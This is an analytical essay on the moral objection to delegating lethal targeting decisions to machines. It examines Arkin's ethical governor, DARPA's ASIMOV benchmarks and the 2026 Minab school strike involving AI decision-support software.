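# Delegating lethal decisions to machines: the objection that algorithms get morality only superficially right

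## The objection and the terms it uses

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Since about 2009, philosophers, roboticists, lawyers and campaigners have argued over whether armies should be free to use such weapons against people. Much of the argument concerns arms races, hacking and legal liability, but one strand concerns moral judgement. Critics in this strand hold that a machine cannot reason subtly about right and wrong, and that even one that follows its rules perfectly may therefore kill people it should have spared, possibly in large numbers.

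### Weapons that select targets and software that suggests them

After someone switches on an autonomous weapon, its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed and radar signals. The weapon applies force when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. This account comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war. The ICRC stressed in a later paper (2026) that the person using the weapon therefore does not know beforehand exactly whom or what it will hit, or when.

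A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence, as a landmine does. A more useful example is Israel's Harpy, a missile that loiters over an area, detects radar transmitters and destroys them. In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2016) pointed out that the Harpy will destroy a radar whether it stands on a military base or on top of a school. Its target profile specifies radar but doesn't account for children nearby. Horowitz also noted that the category has unclear boundaries. If a homing missile counts as "selecting" its target, then autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War.

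According to the ICRC, as of October 2025 militaries generally used autonomous weapons other than mines only against objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and nearly always with an operator who could step in. The moral objection is mainly about weapons that target people who are among other people. That was not general practice, though the ICRC saw military investment moving towards more kinds of targets and situations.

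A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro (2012) imagined a bad one, in which a poorly trained person watches a list of designated targets stream across a screen and presses a button to authorise each attack. Because a person approves each target, the system is formally not an autonomous weapon. But Asaro thought that a person with neither the time nor the information to deliberate may be no better than an automaton. The objection can therefore also apply to decision-support systems when people approve targets without real deliberation.

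### The rules a lethal decision has to satisfy

Three rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, matter throughout this subject. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality prohibits attacks in which the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible, including in their choice of weapon and method, to avoid or at least minimize harm to civilians.

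These take judgment to apply. A combatant who is badly wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting can become one. Asaro cited ICRC guidance that sets three tests for direct participation by a civilian. The act must be likely to damage one side's military operations, or to kill or injure protected people. It must cause that harm directly, in one causal step. And it must be meant to support one party to the conflict against another. A shopkeeper who fires on a soldier to stop an unlawful killing may look just like an insurgent on camera, but he does not meet the third test, because self-defence of that kind is not participation in the war.

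Proportionality is even harder, because the rule sets no numerical threshold. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, observed in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) that a target's value changes from moment to moment, and that lawyers judge a commander's estimate by standards such as "common sense" and "good faith". He thought it remained to be seen whether anyone could translate those standards into a computer program.

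Any such program would be a moral calculus, which here means a procedure that turns facts about a situation into a verdict on whether an act is permitted. It might be a set of written rules, a comparison of numbers, or a model trained on examples.

### Early statements of the objection

In September 2009, Asaro and three colleagues, Jürgen Altmann, Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Its mission statement called for discussion of a ban and held that machines should not make the decision to kill people. In a 2012 article, Asaro argued that the law gives combatants a duty to consider the loss of life their actions may cause, rather than a calculation to perform. He separated the empirical question of whether a machine could reach acceptable performance in such decisions from the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all.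 He held that it ought not to, however well it performed. Even if engineers built a system that told civilians from soldiers better than any human could, he thought armies should use it only to advise a soldier, who would make the decision. Kahn (2022) labels this position "Prohibitionism".

The ethicist Wendell Wallach (2013) used stronger language in *Terminating the Terminator*, calling it *mala in se*, evil in itself, for machines to pick targets and initiate force. He classed it with rape and the use of biological weapons. He argued that machines lack discrimination, empathy and the capacity for proportional judgement, and that nobody can hold them responsible. To those who expected future machines to behave more morally than soldiers, Wallach replied that this was speculation and that war is no place to test it. This reply is slightly at odds with calling the practice evil in itself,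 since good test results would not then make it acceptable. If they could, his objection would be to the present state of engineering.

Heyns's report, dated April 2013, made both complaints and treated them separately. He doubted that robots could read intentions or make qualitative assessments, but accepted that they might comply with the law in some settings, such as when a weapon only returns fire on a traditional battlefield. He then asked whether letting machines decide whom to kill would be inherently wrong even if it saved lives on average, and said that if so, this would override every other consideration. He recommended national moratoria. According to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013), he presented the report to the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May, in the first discussion of the subject by states in an international forum. He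 warned the council of "mechanical slaughter" and asked for a "collective pause".

By then the objection had an organisation behind it, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seven non-governmental organisations had set up in New York in October 2012. At its public launch in London on 23 April 2013, the campaign demanded a pre-emptive treaty ban (*Our campaign and call to action*, 2013). Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, which first coordinated the coalition, said such robots would be "repugnant to the public conscience" (2013). The campaign came closest to the argument about judgement in a later statement on the Stop Killer Robots website, which said that machines lack human characteristics, including compassion, that complex ethical choices require.

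### The argument in steps

Public statements tend to run several claims together. Taken apart, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Choosing whom to kill in war takes fine moral judgement: reading context and intention, weighing things that have no common measure, noticing when a rule does not fit the case.
2. Machines lack that judgement.
3. What they have instead, a moral calculus, can match the right answer without tracking what makes it right.
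4. So machines will sometimes produce grave wrongs that pass every check people apply to them.
5. So the choice of whom to kill should not be theirs.

Premise 1 is about killing and would hold whoever did the choosing. Premise 2 has a modest version and an ambitious one. Heyns mostly defended the modest version, which is about what sensors and software could do in 2013 and might do later. Human Rights Watch (2018) defended the ambitious version, that no improvement in technology can solve the problem because only compassion and human experience qualify someone to make the decision. Philosophers have tried to support this by arguing that good moral judgement can't be codified, meaning written out as a complete set of rules. If that is right and machines can only follow written rules, no machine will ever have such judgement. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made roughly this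 case in 2015.

The legal philosopher John Danaher doubted premise 2 when he discussed their paper on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. He noted that machine learning lets a system infer its own principles from large sets of sample cases, without anyone writing out the rules, and he warned that claims about what artificial intelligence can never do have often proved wrong. Later developments support that warning. Asaro wrote in 2012 that no known algorithm could consider contradictory legal perspectives and draw insight from them. Language models now routinely produce arguments of that kind, so anyone defending premise 2 has to say that producing the argument is different from exercising the judgement.

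The objection therefore depends mainly on premise 3, which is meant to hold for any machine without moral understanding, however good its answers. Moral performance is giving acceptable moral answers; moral competence is giving them because of the considerations that make them right. Under premise 3, such a machine may have moral performance but lacks moral competence.

Premise 4 is a weak prediction as it stands, because soldiers also "sometimes" commit such wrongs. Heyns conceded that humans too launch attacks based on a flawed understanding of the circumstances. To reach the conclusion, a critic needs a further claim. The critic might say that machines will commit these wrongs more often than people, or that their wrongs will be harder to catch, but then the argument depends on evidence that could change. Or the critic might say that a killing without moral understanding behind it is wrong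 even when the right person dies. Evidence about error rates couldn't refute that claim, but it is a much stronger assumption.

### Superficially correct decisions

A decision is superficially correct when it passes the test applied to it but is still defective. Critics of autonomous weapons use this idea in three senses, which require different remedies.

In one sense of "superficially right", the rule permits the act but the act is still wrong. Horowitz describes an enemy combatant who seems about to surrender but is still a lawful target. A human soldier might spare him, but a robot following its orders would kill him.

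In another case, the reasoning is valid but starts from a false premise. Heyns mentions the example of a civilian carrying a large piece of metal. If the software labels the metal a rifle, every later step follows from that label, and the attack would have been lawful had the label been true.

In the last sense, the output is right, but the moral reasons for it play no part in producing it. For example, a weapon holds its fire on a man with his hands up because his outline does not match its target profile. This is the right outcome, but the weapon did not identify his raised hands as a surrender.

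Better sensors and records help with false facts. A rule that is too coarse needs to be refined, or a person needs the authority to depart from it. Missing reasons are different because nobody has been wrongly killed, and the weapon would get full marks on a test that scores only outputs. Some people doubt that anything has gone wrong in this case. Danaher asks his readers to compare a soldier with a machine. The soldier has sound moral judgement but, through slowness and mistakes in the field, attacks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time. The machine has no moral reasons and attacks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time. The figures are invented, but it is hard to feel sure that the soldier is the better choice. The critic's best answer is probably practical. A weapon that spares people because of their outline will stop sparing them when the outline changes, for instance when a man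 who wants to surrender is lying wounded on the ground.

### What counts as an atrocity

The gravest form of the objection is that a machine's correct calculation could end in an atrocity. Whether it could depends on what an atrocity is. The philosopher Claudia Card built a theory of evil around atrocities, with the Holocaust, Hiroshima and the My Lai massacre among her examples. Her 2002 definition of an evil, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is a reasonably foreseeable harm that someone culpably inflicts, tolerates or maintains, and that deprives others, or seriously risks depriving them, of what they need for a tolerable life or a decent death. This definition covers evils in general, and atrocities are the cases where those features are most obvious. Here, "atrocity" means a grave harm to many people that involves serious wrongdoing.

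The word "culpable" is hard to apply to machines. Card held that earthquakes and floods are not evils if no moral agent causes them or could prevent them, however many people they kill. As Heyns wrote, robots have no moral agency. So if an autonomous weapon destroys a village, the destruction can seem to be a catastrophe but not an atrocity.

Looking at the people involved often resolves the puzzle. Card told the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2001) that wrongdoing need not be malicious and can be negligent, reckless or callous from indifference. A commander who releases a weapon knowing that it cannot tell farmers from fighters easily meets that description. The hard case is in premise 4, where the designers were careful, the weapon passed its tests, the commander followed procedure and the villagers died anyway. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a wrongful harm for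 which nobody can fairly be blamed. Asaro worried that such weapons would shield commanders from liability for what would otherwise count as a war crime.

By 2010 Card had changed her definition of evils to "reasonably foreseeable intolerable harms produced by inexcusable wrongs", which the Perpetrator Studies Network (2021) quotes. The University of Wisconsin–Madison reported that she made the change to capture evils that many people commit together, where each may have only a small part. The new definition suits a weapon with hundreds of designers, testers and officers behind it. But it doesn't settle whether their wrongs are inexcusable, because a passed check is the sort of thing people offer as an excuse. A reviewer of the 2010 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asked whether those who bring about an intolerable event can have any excuse. If they cannot, harm alone makes something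 an evil, and it is difficult to exclude the flood from the definition.

The critic could reply that the wrong would lie in the government's decision to field the weapons. Anyone who accepts premise 4 already expects weapons of this kind to cause such deaths sometimes, so the harm is foreseeable when the government makes that decision, even if nobody could have predicted which village would be hit. But the critic must then treat the machine's lack of moral judgement as one fact among others that the government ought to have weighed, along with how often soldiers in the same place would have killed the wrong people.

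Defenders of autonomous weapons make two main replies. The first, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin has made, is that machines could commit fewer wrongs in war than soldiers do because they do not panic, tire or take revenge. The second is that a weapon is a tool, so the person who launches it makes the lethal decision and is responsible for it. The ICRC, which wants new legal limits on these weapons, also accepts that this person makes the decision.

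## Rules in code: a weapon that checks each shot against the laws of war

Arkin's reply depends on a machine that can apply the laws of war, and he has tried to build one. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), a report on a three-year project for the US Army Research Office, describes an artificial "conscience" for armed robots. Its limits come from the laws of war and from rules of engagement, the orders that set when troops on a given mission may fire. A software component called the ethical governor checks each lethal action the weapon proposes against coded rules and blocks any that fail. Arkin built the prototype with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan at the Georgia Institute of Technology. It is probably still the fullest public design of a moral calculus for killing. Because the team published its algorithms, tables and test cases, anyone can trace a decision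 through the system and look for the point where it goes wrong.

### From sensor readings to permission

The governor sits between the controller, which steers the drone and proposes attacks, and the hardware that releases weapons. It is named after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines running within safe limits. Each time the controller proposes an attack, the governor turns information from sensors, the mission's orders and outside intelligence into short statements that are either true or false. Examples are "the target is inside the kill zone" (an area where the mission's orders allow attacks) and "the target is near a medical facility".

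The perception software labels each object, for example as a combatant or non-combatant, with a level of certainty. If the certainty passes a threshold that people set before the mission, the statement "the target is discriminated" becomes true. Every later rule uses only that statement, not the level of certainty, so it treats a target that barely passed the threshold the same as one that passed easily.

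Those rules are of two kinds. Prohibitions forbid an attack and come mostly from the laws of war. Obligations require one and come from the rules of engagement. Each rule is a logical formula with a description in ordinary English attached. The rule protecting cultural property, for instance, forbids an attack if the target is discriminated and is near a cultural landmark. In plain words, the procedure runs like this:

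```
Preconditions: the weapon has authority to use lethal force,
military necessity exists, and a person has accepted responsibility.

IF certainty about the target is below the threshold:
    do not fire
ELSE IF any prohibition applies:
    do not fire, and report the reason
    (if the target has surrendered or is wounded,
     tell friendly troops to take him prisoner)
ELSE IF no obligation applies:
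    do not fire
ELSE:
    search for a weapon and a release point
    IF the search succeeds: fire
    ELSE: do not fire
```

Any prohibition stops the attack. If there is none, the attack still needs at least one obligation to proceed to the search. This second requirement is more unusual. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argued that legal permission is not enough to justify killing, and that the mission's orders must also require it. This stops a weapon from shooting at someone merely because he is a lawful target in view. But once the law permits an attack and the orders require it, only the estimate of collateral damage can still prevent it. The design has no branch for mercy, so it can attack lawful targets that a person would spare.

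### How the governor picks a weapon

The search for a weapon is where the design deals with proportionality. For each weapon the team made up a set of figures. These are the ones for an attack on a small convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Effectiveness against the convoy | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to non-combatants | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
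| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 (500 lb guided bomb) | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

A second table, also hypothetical, sets how much collateral damage the governor allows. Military necessity here means the target's priority, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
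|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Levels 3 and 4 have identical rows, so the choice between them has no effect. Level 5 is more worrying. It allows "high" collateral damage, the top category, so the amount of collateral damage can never stop an attack on a target at this level. The prohibitions still protect a hospital, but people in an ordinary street depend entirely on the judgment of whoever rated the target 5. The published table also doesn't define "low", "medium" and "high" with numbers, as armies that use casualty thresholds have to do.

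The search itself goes as follows:

```
Take the weapon that is most effective against this target.
REPEAT:
    FOR each release point from which it would neutralise the target:
        IF the strike would break no prohibition:
            estimate the carnage
            keep the point if its carnage is the lowest so far
    IF there is a permitted point with tolerable carnage:
        RETURN this weapon and this point, and stop
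    ELSE:
        take a less effective weapon
        (if none is left, RETURN failure: do not fire)
```

"Carnage" is the designers' own word. It covers damage to buildings and casualties among non-combatants, enemy combatants and friendly forces. The published account gives no weights for adding these together, so nobody can tell how many walls count as much as a life. (The original pseudocode also compares the wrong quantity with the limit at the end. It uses the carnage of the last release point tried, where it must mean the lowest one found. This is presumably a slip, and the version above corrects it.)

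The algorithm minimises carnage only among the release points for one weapon. Suppose the bomb's best release point would probably kill one civilian, and the missile's best point would kill none. If the table allows one death for this target, the search returns the bomb and never evaluates the missile. The bomb passes every test in the program, even though the drone was also carrying the less harmful missile.

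There can be good reasons to prefer the bomb. A missile that leaves the convoy intact may lead to a second attack, or let the convoy reach a village and kill people there. But the program doesn't estimate either risk. It selects the bomb because its search starts with the most effective weapon and stops before testing the rest. An engineer could fix this fairly easily by having the program test every weapon before choosing, so the early stop is a flaw in this version and only weak evidence against coded rules in general.

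### A funeral inside the kill zone

In the first simulated scenario, the drone finds a "muster", a gathering of enemy fighters, at a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The controller proposes an attack, as it does for every enemy it identifies in the demonstration. The governor generates statements that the target is discriminated, is a muster, is inside the kill zone and is near a cultural landmark. The last statement triggers the rule on cultural property, so the governor blocks the attack and records the reason. The drone then continues its mission.

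The scenario re-enacts a real decision. In July 2006, US forces in Afghanistan had about 100 suspected Taliban fighters in their sights and held fire, according to AFP's *Growing Taliban Insurgency Stalks NATO*. CBS News reported a claim by NBC News that Army officers had wanted to fire missiles from a Predator drone, but rules of engagement barring attacks on cemeteries had prevented them. The military said in a statement that the group was on the grounds of a cemetery and was probably holding a funeral.

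The governor's rule contains only the first fact. If the mourners leave the cemetery and walk far enough down the road, still inside the kill zone, the statement about the landmark becomes false and no other statement changes. The men are still a discriminated muster, and Arkin and colleagues treat attacking such targets as an obligation in this scenario. If there are no civilians near the road, the search will find a release point with tolerable carnage, and the governor will permit an attack on the same men at the same funeral.

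That permission might be correct. Enemy fighters do not obviously stop being lawful targets when they bury someone, and some American officers were apparently willing to attack them among the graves. But if the funeral itself was a reason to hold fire, the first result was right only by coincidence, because the governor blocked the attack based on where the mourners stood. The rule can also err in the other direction by protecting fighters who shoot from behind the headstones, since the formula has no term for what people near a landmark are doing.

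The team could add a rule about funerals. The perception software would then have to recognise a funeral from the air, and somebody would have to decide when a funeral ends. The team would add more rules as people thought of other cases. The dispute about codifiability is over whether such a list could ever be complete.

### A convoy, a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi

In the second scenario, an enemy convoy is in another kill zone. A hospital is a short distance to the west, a heavily populated block of flats is to the north, and a stationary, clearly identified taxi is to the south. The drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs.

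No prohibition covers the convoy itself, and the orders include an obligation to engage convoys, so the governor moves on to the search, starting with the bomb. Some release points are prohibited because the bomb would damage the hospital. Others would damage the flats, which is more collateral damage than a target of this priority justifies. The search then finds a point from which the bomb damages neither building. The designers call this release point ethical, though they acknowledge that the bomb may kill the people in the taxi. They first rate the necessity of targets in the area at 2, "relatively low", and later call it moderate. At either level, the table allows a small number of civilian deaths.

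The designers explain that no release point could completely remove the risk to civilians. That is believable for the bomb, which endangers non-combatants within 2,000 feet, but the same table gives a radius of only 20 feet for a Hellfire missile. The published search would not have tried the Hellfire, because it had already found an acceptable release point for the bomb. Each missile has only a 20 per cent chance of success, but the drone has four. If the shots are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent, well below the bomb's 90 per cent. Commanders would disagree about whether the difference justifies a risk to a taxi driver. They don't get that choice from the governor, because its procedure returns only one weapon and one release point.

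The search doesn't consider time either. It compares weapons and places, and the drone fires when the search finds an acceptable pair. A pilot might wait a few minutes to see whether the taxi drives off. The rule of precaution seems to favour waiting if the convoy is staying where it is.

A block of flats can be outside the 500-foot circle for damage to buildings but inside the 2,000-foot circle for harm to non-combatants. The designers report that civilian casualties stay low at the chosen point, but they do not explain how the program counts people indoors.

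The strike may still be lawful, because proportionality allows some expected civilian deaths and a convoy can be an important target. But the search doesn't justify calling the release point ethical. The designers say their procedure applies the principle of double intention, which they take from the philosopher Michael Walzer. This principle requires attackers to try to reduce civilian casualties as far as possible and to accept sacrifices in doing so. A search that stops at the first tolerable result doesn't meet that standard.

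### What the design assumes, and how Arkin defends it

The largest assumption is that the weapon can reliably identify what it is looking at. The designers acknowledge this, and they expected technology to make it possible eventually, even in the confusion of battle. In both scenarios, the identification is correct. If the perception software mistook a wedding party for a muster, the governor would apply the same rules and might well permit the attack.

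People also supply much of what looks like the machine's moral reasoning. They set the certainty thresholds and the priority of each target, draw the kill zones and translate the law into formulas. Arkin and colleagues accepted that this puts great responsibility on whoever writes and translates the rules. Their prototype ran only in simulation, and they called their constraints a proof of concept that would not necessarily capture everything a battlefield requires. In the conclusion of an earlier design report, Arkin described the work as "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (reproduced in Schneier, 2008, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*).

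The team deliberately kept machine learning of the neural-network kind out of the ethical components so that people could read and correct the rules. This choice is attractive, but it makes only the rules readable. They operate on statements from perception software, and being able to read the rules helps little if nobody can explain why that software labelled a truck as a tank.

Arkin's main defence is that the governor never starts an attack. It can only block or modify one that the rest of the system has proposed, so adding it should make an armed robot safer than the same robot without it. This seems right, except where the modification itself does harm. The defence gives less support to deploying an armed robot in the first place. In the demonstrations, the controller proposes to attack every enemy it finds, so the governor alone determines which of them are attacked, though the team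 said that a fielded controller would probably have ethical limits of its own. A commander who trusts the governor might also send the robot to places where he would not otherwise have sent it. In that case, the robot should be compared with no robot, or with soldiers.

People can also override the governor in two ways. An operator can cancel an attack immediately. To force an attack that the governor has blocked, two people must each authorise it separately, and the system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues wrote that it might be wise to leave out this second kind of override, which they described as "potentially leading to atrocities". They thought that without it the system could err only by not firing.

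Arkin's team worried that people would make the machine kill when its rules forbid it, whereas critics fear that it will kill wrongly with nobody able to intervene. Both worries can be justified, in different cases. The claim that the system errs only towards restraint assumes that its statements are true and its rules adequate. If those assumptions fail, it can also err by firing, as it might with the wedding party.

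In an opinion survey from the same project, 59 per cent of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical, though 56 per cent rejected letting such a robot take human life in open warfare or covert operations. The sample leaned towards young men from the United States and Western Europe who liked robots, so it is a poor guide to public opinion.

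Before the mission starts, a separate program called the responsibility advisor shows the operator each obligation one at a time, along with any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and prompts the operator to type their name to accept responsibility. The team tested it on the cemetery case and on a mission modelled on a video in which the crew of an Apache helicopter shoots three insurgents and is then told to kill the wounded survivor. The advisor displayed the relevant rules on prisoners. Because one of the experimenters played the operator, the test showed only that the warnings appear on screen, not whether they change what operators do.

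### From coding ethics to measuring it

Arkin finished the Army project without learning whether anyone would use it. He told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such work and "get little or no feedback". He told the robotics website Robohub that his laboratory later developed a version of the governor for health care.

More recent military work has concentrated on testing. In January 2024, DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, called for proposals in *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024). The programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform in it. That December, DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations and stressed that the programme builds neither weapons nor the algorithms that run them. The programme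 manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* described ASIMOV as a two-phase, 24-month programme, so contracts awarded in late 2024 would end at about the end of 2026. DARPA's official programme page, *ASIMOV*, reports no results and describes the benchmarks as work the programme will do.

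The most detailed result so far comes from a team led by the software company Kitware. The team received a $3.9 million ASIMOV contract, according to Kitware (2024). *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) breaks down five Defense Department principles, that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, into 135 things a simulator can observe, such as whether a drone detects a particular vehicle.

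In their worked example, Diller and colleagues rate the "ethical difficulty" of classifying vehicles from 10 to 100, based on rain, fog, altitude and time of day. The difficulty of a test is the lowest of these ratings, so a flight in thick fog without rain rates only 10. They chose the lowest rating so that a successful test would not certify a system for more than the test's easiest condition. This is sensibly cautious, but fog makes a vehicle hard to see, and it is odd to call that ethical difficulty. A clear view of a surrendering boy with a rifle might score close to the minimum on the same factors.

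The way the benchmark combines scores can also raise a drone's score when it fails a check. Suppose a drone passes three checks with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50. Its score is the lowest of these, 30, with a confidence of 100 per cent. If it fails the easiest check on a second run, the calculation drops that check and takes the lowest of the other two, so the score rises to 50 and the confidence falls to 67 per cent. Averaged over both runs, the score is 40 and the confidence is 83 per cent. A buyer who looks only at the score would be misled. Reporting the two figures together avoids this, provided people read both.

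The team tried the benchmark on a simple simulated drone that searched an area and reported on military assets such as mobile radars. They ran the drone in 215 configurations, which varied in how many civilians were present and how near they were, among other things. The drone was good at classifying civilians, enemies and other objects, and usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets that were close to bystanders, even in the easier configurations. Diller and colleagues concluded that it shouldn't operate where bystanders are likely.

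This finding is useful because the drone would have passed an ordinary performance test. It could recognise civilians well enough, but that information had too little effect on what it did next. The benchmark revealed the problem because its list of behaviours to check included marking targets near bystanders. The list has the same weakness as the governor's list of prohibitions, since a drone that attacks mourners on the road will pass if nobody has listed funerals.

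Arkin has joined this work too, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a DARPA-funded paper written with Wagner and colleagues, including Lockheed Martin staff. The paper turns the convoy, the hospital and the taxi into a test case for other people's weapons. It proposes a score with a number for legal compliance, where 0 means illegal and 1 means the minimum that a military lawyer would accept. An optional letter marks ethical capabilities beyond the law, such as A for double intention. The governor would be unlikely to earn an A, since its search accepted the bomb without trying the missile.

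The letters are a significant concession, because they imply that a weapon can comply with the law and still fall short ethically. The paper's example is child soldiers, whom a soldier under attack may lawfully shoot but might find another way to deal with. Testers must still decide how much a missing letter should matter when the number is good.

Similar scoring has reached officer training. *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bartelt, 2026) describes a West Point project on software that gives an ethical score to tactical decisions involving autonomous weapons. The score is a teaching aid, and a person makes the decision.

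*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes instead that an autonomous weapon set its own weights. The weapon simulates many scenarios with different levels of force protection (keeping its own side safe) and proportionality, uses the results to work out how much each should count, and then decides whether to fire. Arkin's table of military necessity is crude, but a lawyer can read it before the mission and object to the last row. Weights the weapon derives itself would be harder to challenge in advance. The proposal also keeps the governor's largest assumption, that there is a "trusted" system for recognising and tracking targets.

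## False records processed correctly: the strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The missiles seem to have landed where people had aimed them. But US intelligence records reportedly still listed the school as part of a naval base about ten years after that had stopped being true.

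The missiles were Tomahawks, which fly to coordinates that people choose, so they were not autonomous weapons. The software in question, the Maven Smart System, is a decision-support system. It combines surveillance, intelligence and other data, and it helped to identify the campaign's targets, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. A person reportedly made the final decision. Minab still matters to the argument about delegation because it seems to be a real case of valid reasoning from a false premise, like Heyns's example of software that labels a piece of metal as a rifle.

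### A school on a former base

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. NPR reviewed old satellite images and found that a wall separating the school from the base went up some time between 2013 and 2016 (Michigan Public, 2026). The New York Times (2026) dated the separation to the same years, though it was unclear exactly when the school opened. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that satellite images also showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings years before the attack.

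An early legal analysis in Just Security notes that the Guard's navy still used other buildings on the same block, which made them lawful targets. Shiva Amelirad, a union representative who taught in Iran for 18 years, said the school was one of more than 30 with the same name for children whose families had close ties to the Guard or other state institutions. She added that children are civilians whatever their family background, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

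These links could have made the old record look more accurate than it was. An analyst or a program searching for signs of the Guard might have found real ones, such as officers bringing their children to the gate each morning, and counted them as confirmation. Nobody has reported that this happened, but the possibility is a reason to doubt that more data would have been enough.

The air strikes on Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time, and the provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). UN investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. Two missiles hit the school a short time apart. The first hit the lower floor. The second hit upstairs, where children had gone by then. These details come from *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes*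 (2026) by YAC News, an activist site that quotes the UN report at length.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175. The UN mission reported 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) adds that 123 of them were children, including fifteen six-year-olds. Minab's prosecutor counted 156: 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, although these add up to 155. Iranian state media reported 168, according to Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175.

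### What the UN mission concluded

The UN Human Rights Council created its fact-finding mission on Iran in 2022 to investigate the repression of protests. In September 2026 the mission reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. Specialists identified the missile as a Tomahawk. The mission concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike next door.

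The mission's chair, Sara Hossain, told the council that it had interviewed 73 witnesses and used satellite images, videos and photographs, but had no access to Iran (recorded in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, 2026). The interviews were for the whole report, which also covers Iran's killing of protesters. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the mission also tried to meet US officials and got no response. The mission's finding that the missile was aimed at the school is therefore much firmer than anything it could establish about what American planners believed.

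The mission called the attack indiscriminate, even though it was aimed at one chosen building, and based this on what the attackers did to check the target. It found that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military objective, as Lotz reported. It also found that this failure went "beyond mere negligence" to recklessness. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the passages on negligence and recklessness, but his summary, that the US "intentionally targeted" the school, is easy to misread. The attackers meant to hit the building, but they could have done so recklessly, without knowing there were children in it.

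Human Rights Watch reached a similar view from press accounts of the US military's inquiry, and said the attack could not be reduced to "a blameless mistake". In *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, the legal scholars Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) have since begun a longer examination of whether the strike broke international humanitarian law.

If the mission is right about recklessness, the strike was an atrocity by Claudia Card's definition, even if nobody wanted to kill a child. Somebody would also be at fault, so there would be no responsibility gap in principle. But the mission's finding is about a state, not an individual, and the Pentagon has not said publicly who approved the target.

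### What officials have told reporters

Most of what the public knows about the targeting comes from unnamed officials describing an inquiry that the Pentagon had not published by late October. The United States has not officially accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said in June that "nobody did that on purpose".

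The most consistent claim is that the data was old. Reports of a preliminary inquiry in March said that officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* traced the outdated data they used to the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. In June, Bloomberg's sources blamed several errors and poor coordination between agencies, according to Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026).

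Bloomberg published a longer investigation in September. According to Chennamkulath's account of it, at least some US intelligence analysts had noticed the changes at the site, but the information never reached the main database that planners used for targeting, so they planned the strike using incorrect information. Officials also spoke of compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI.

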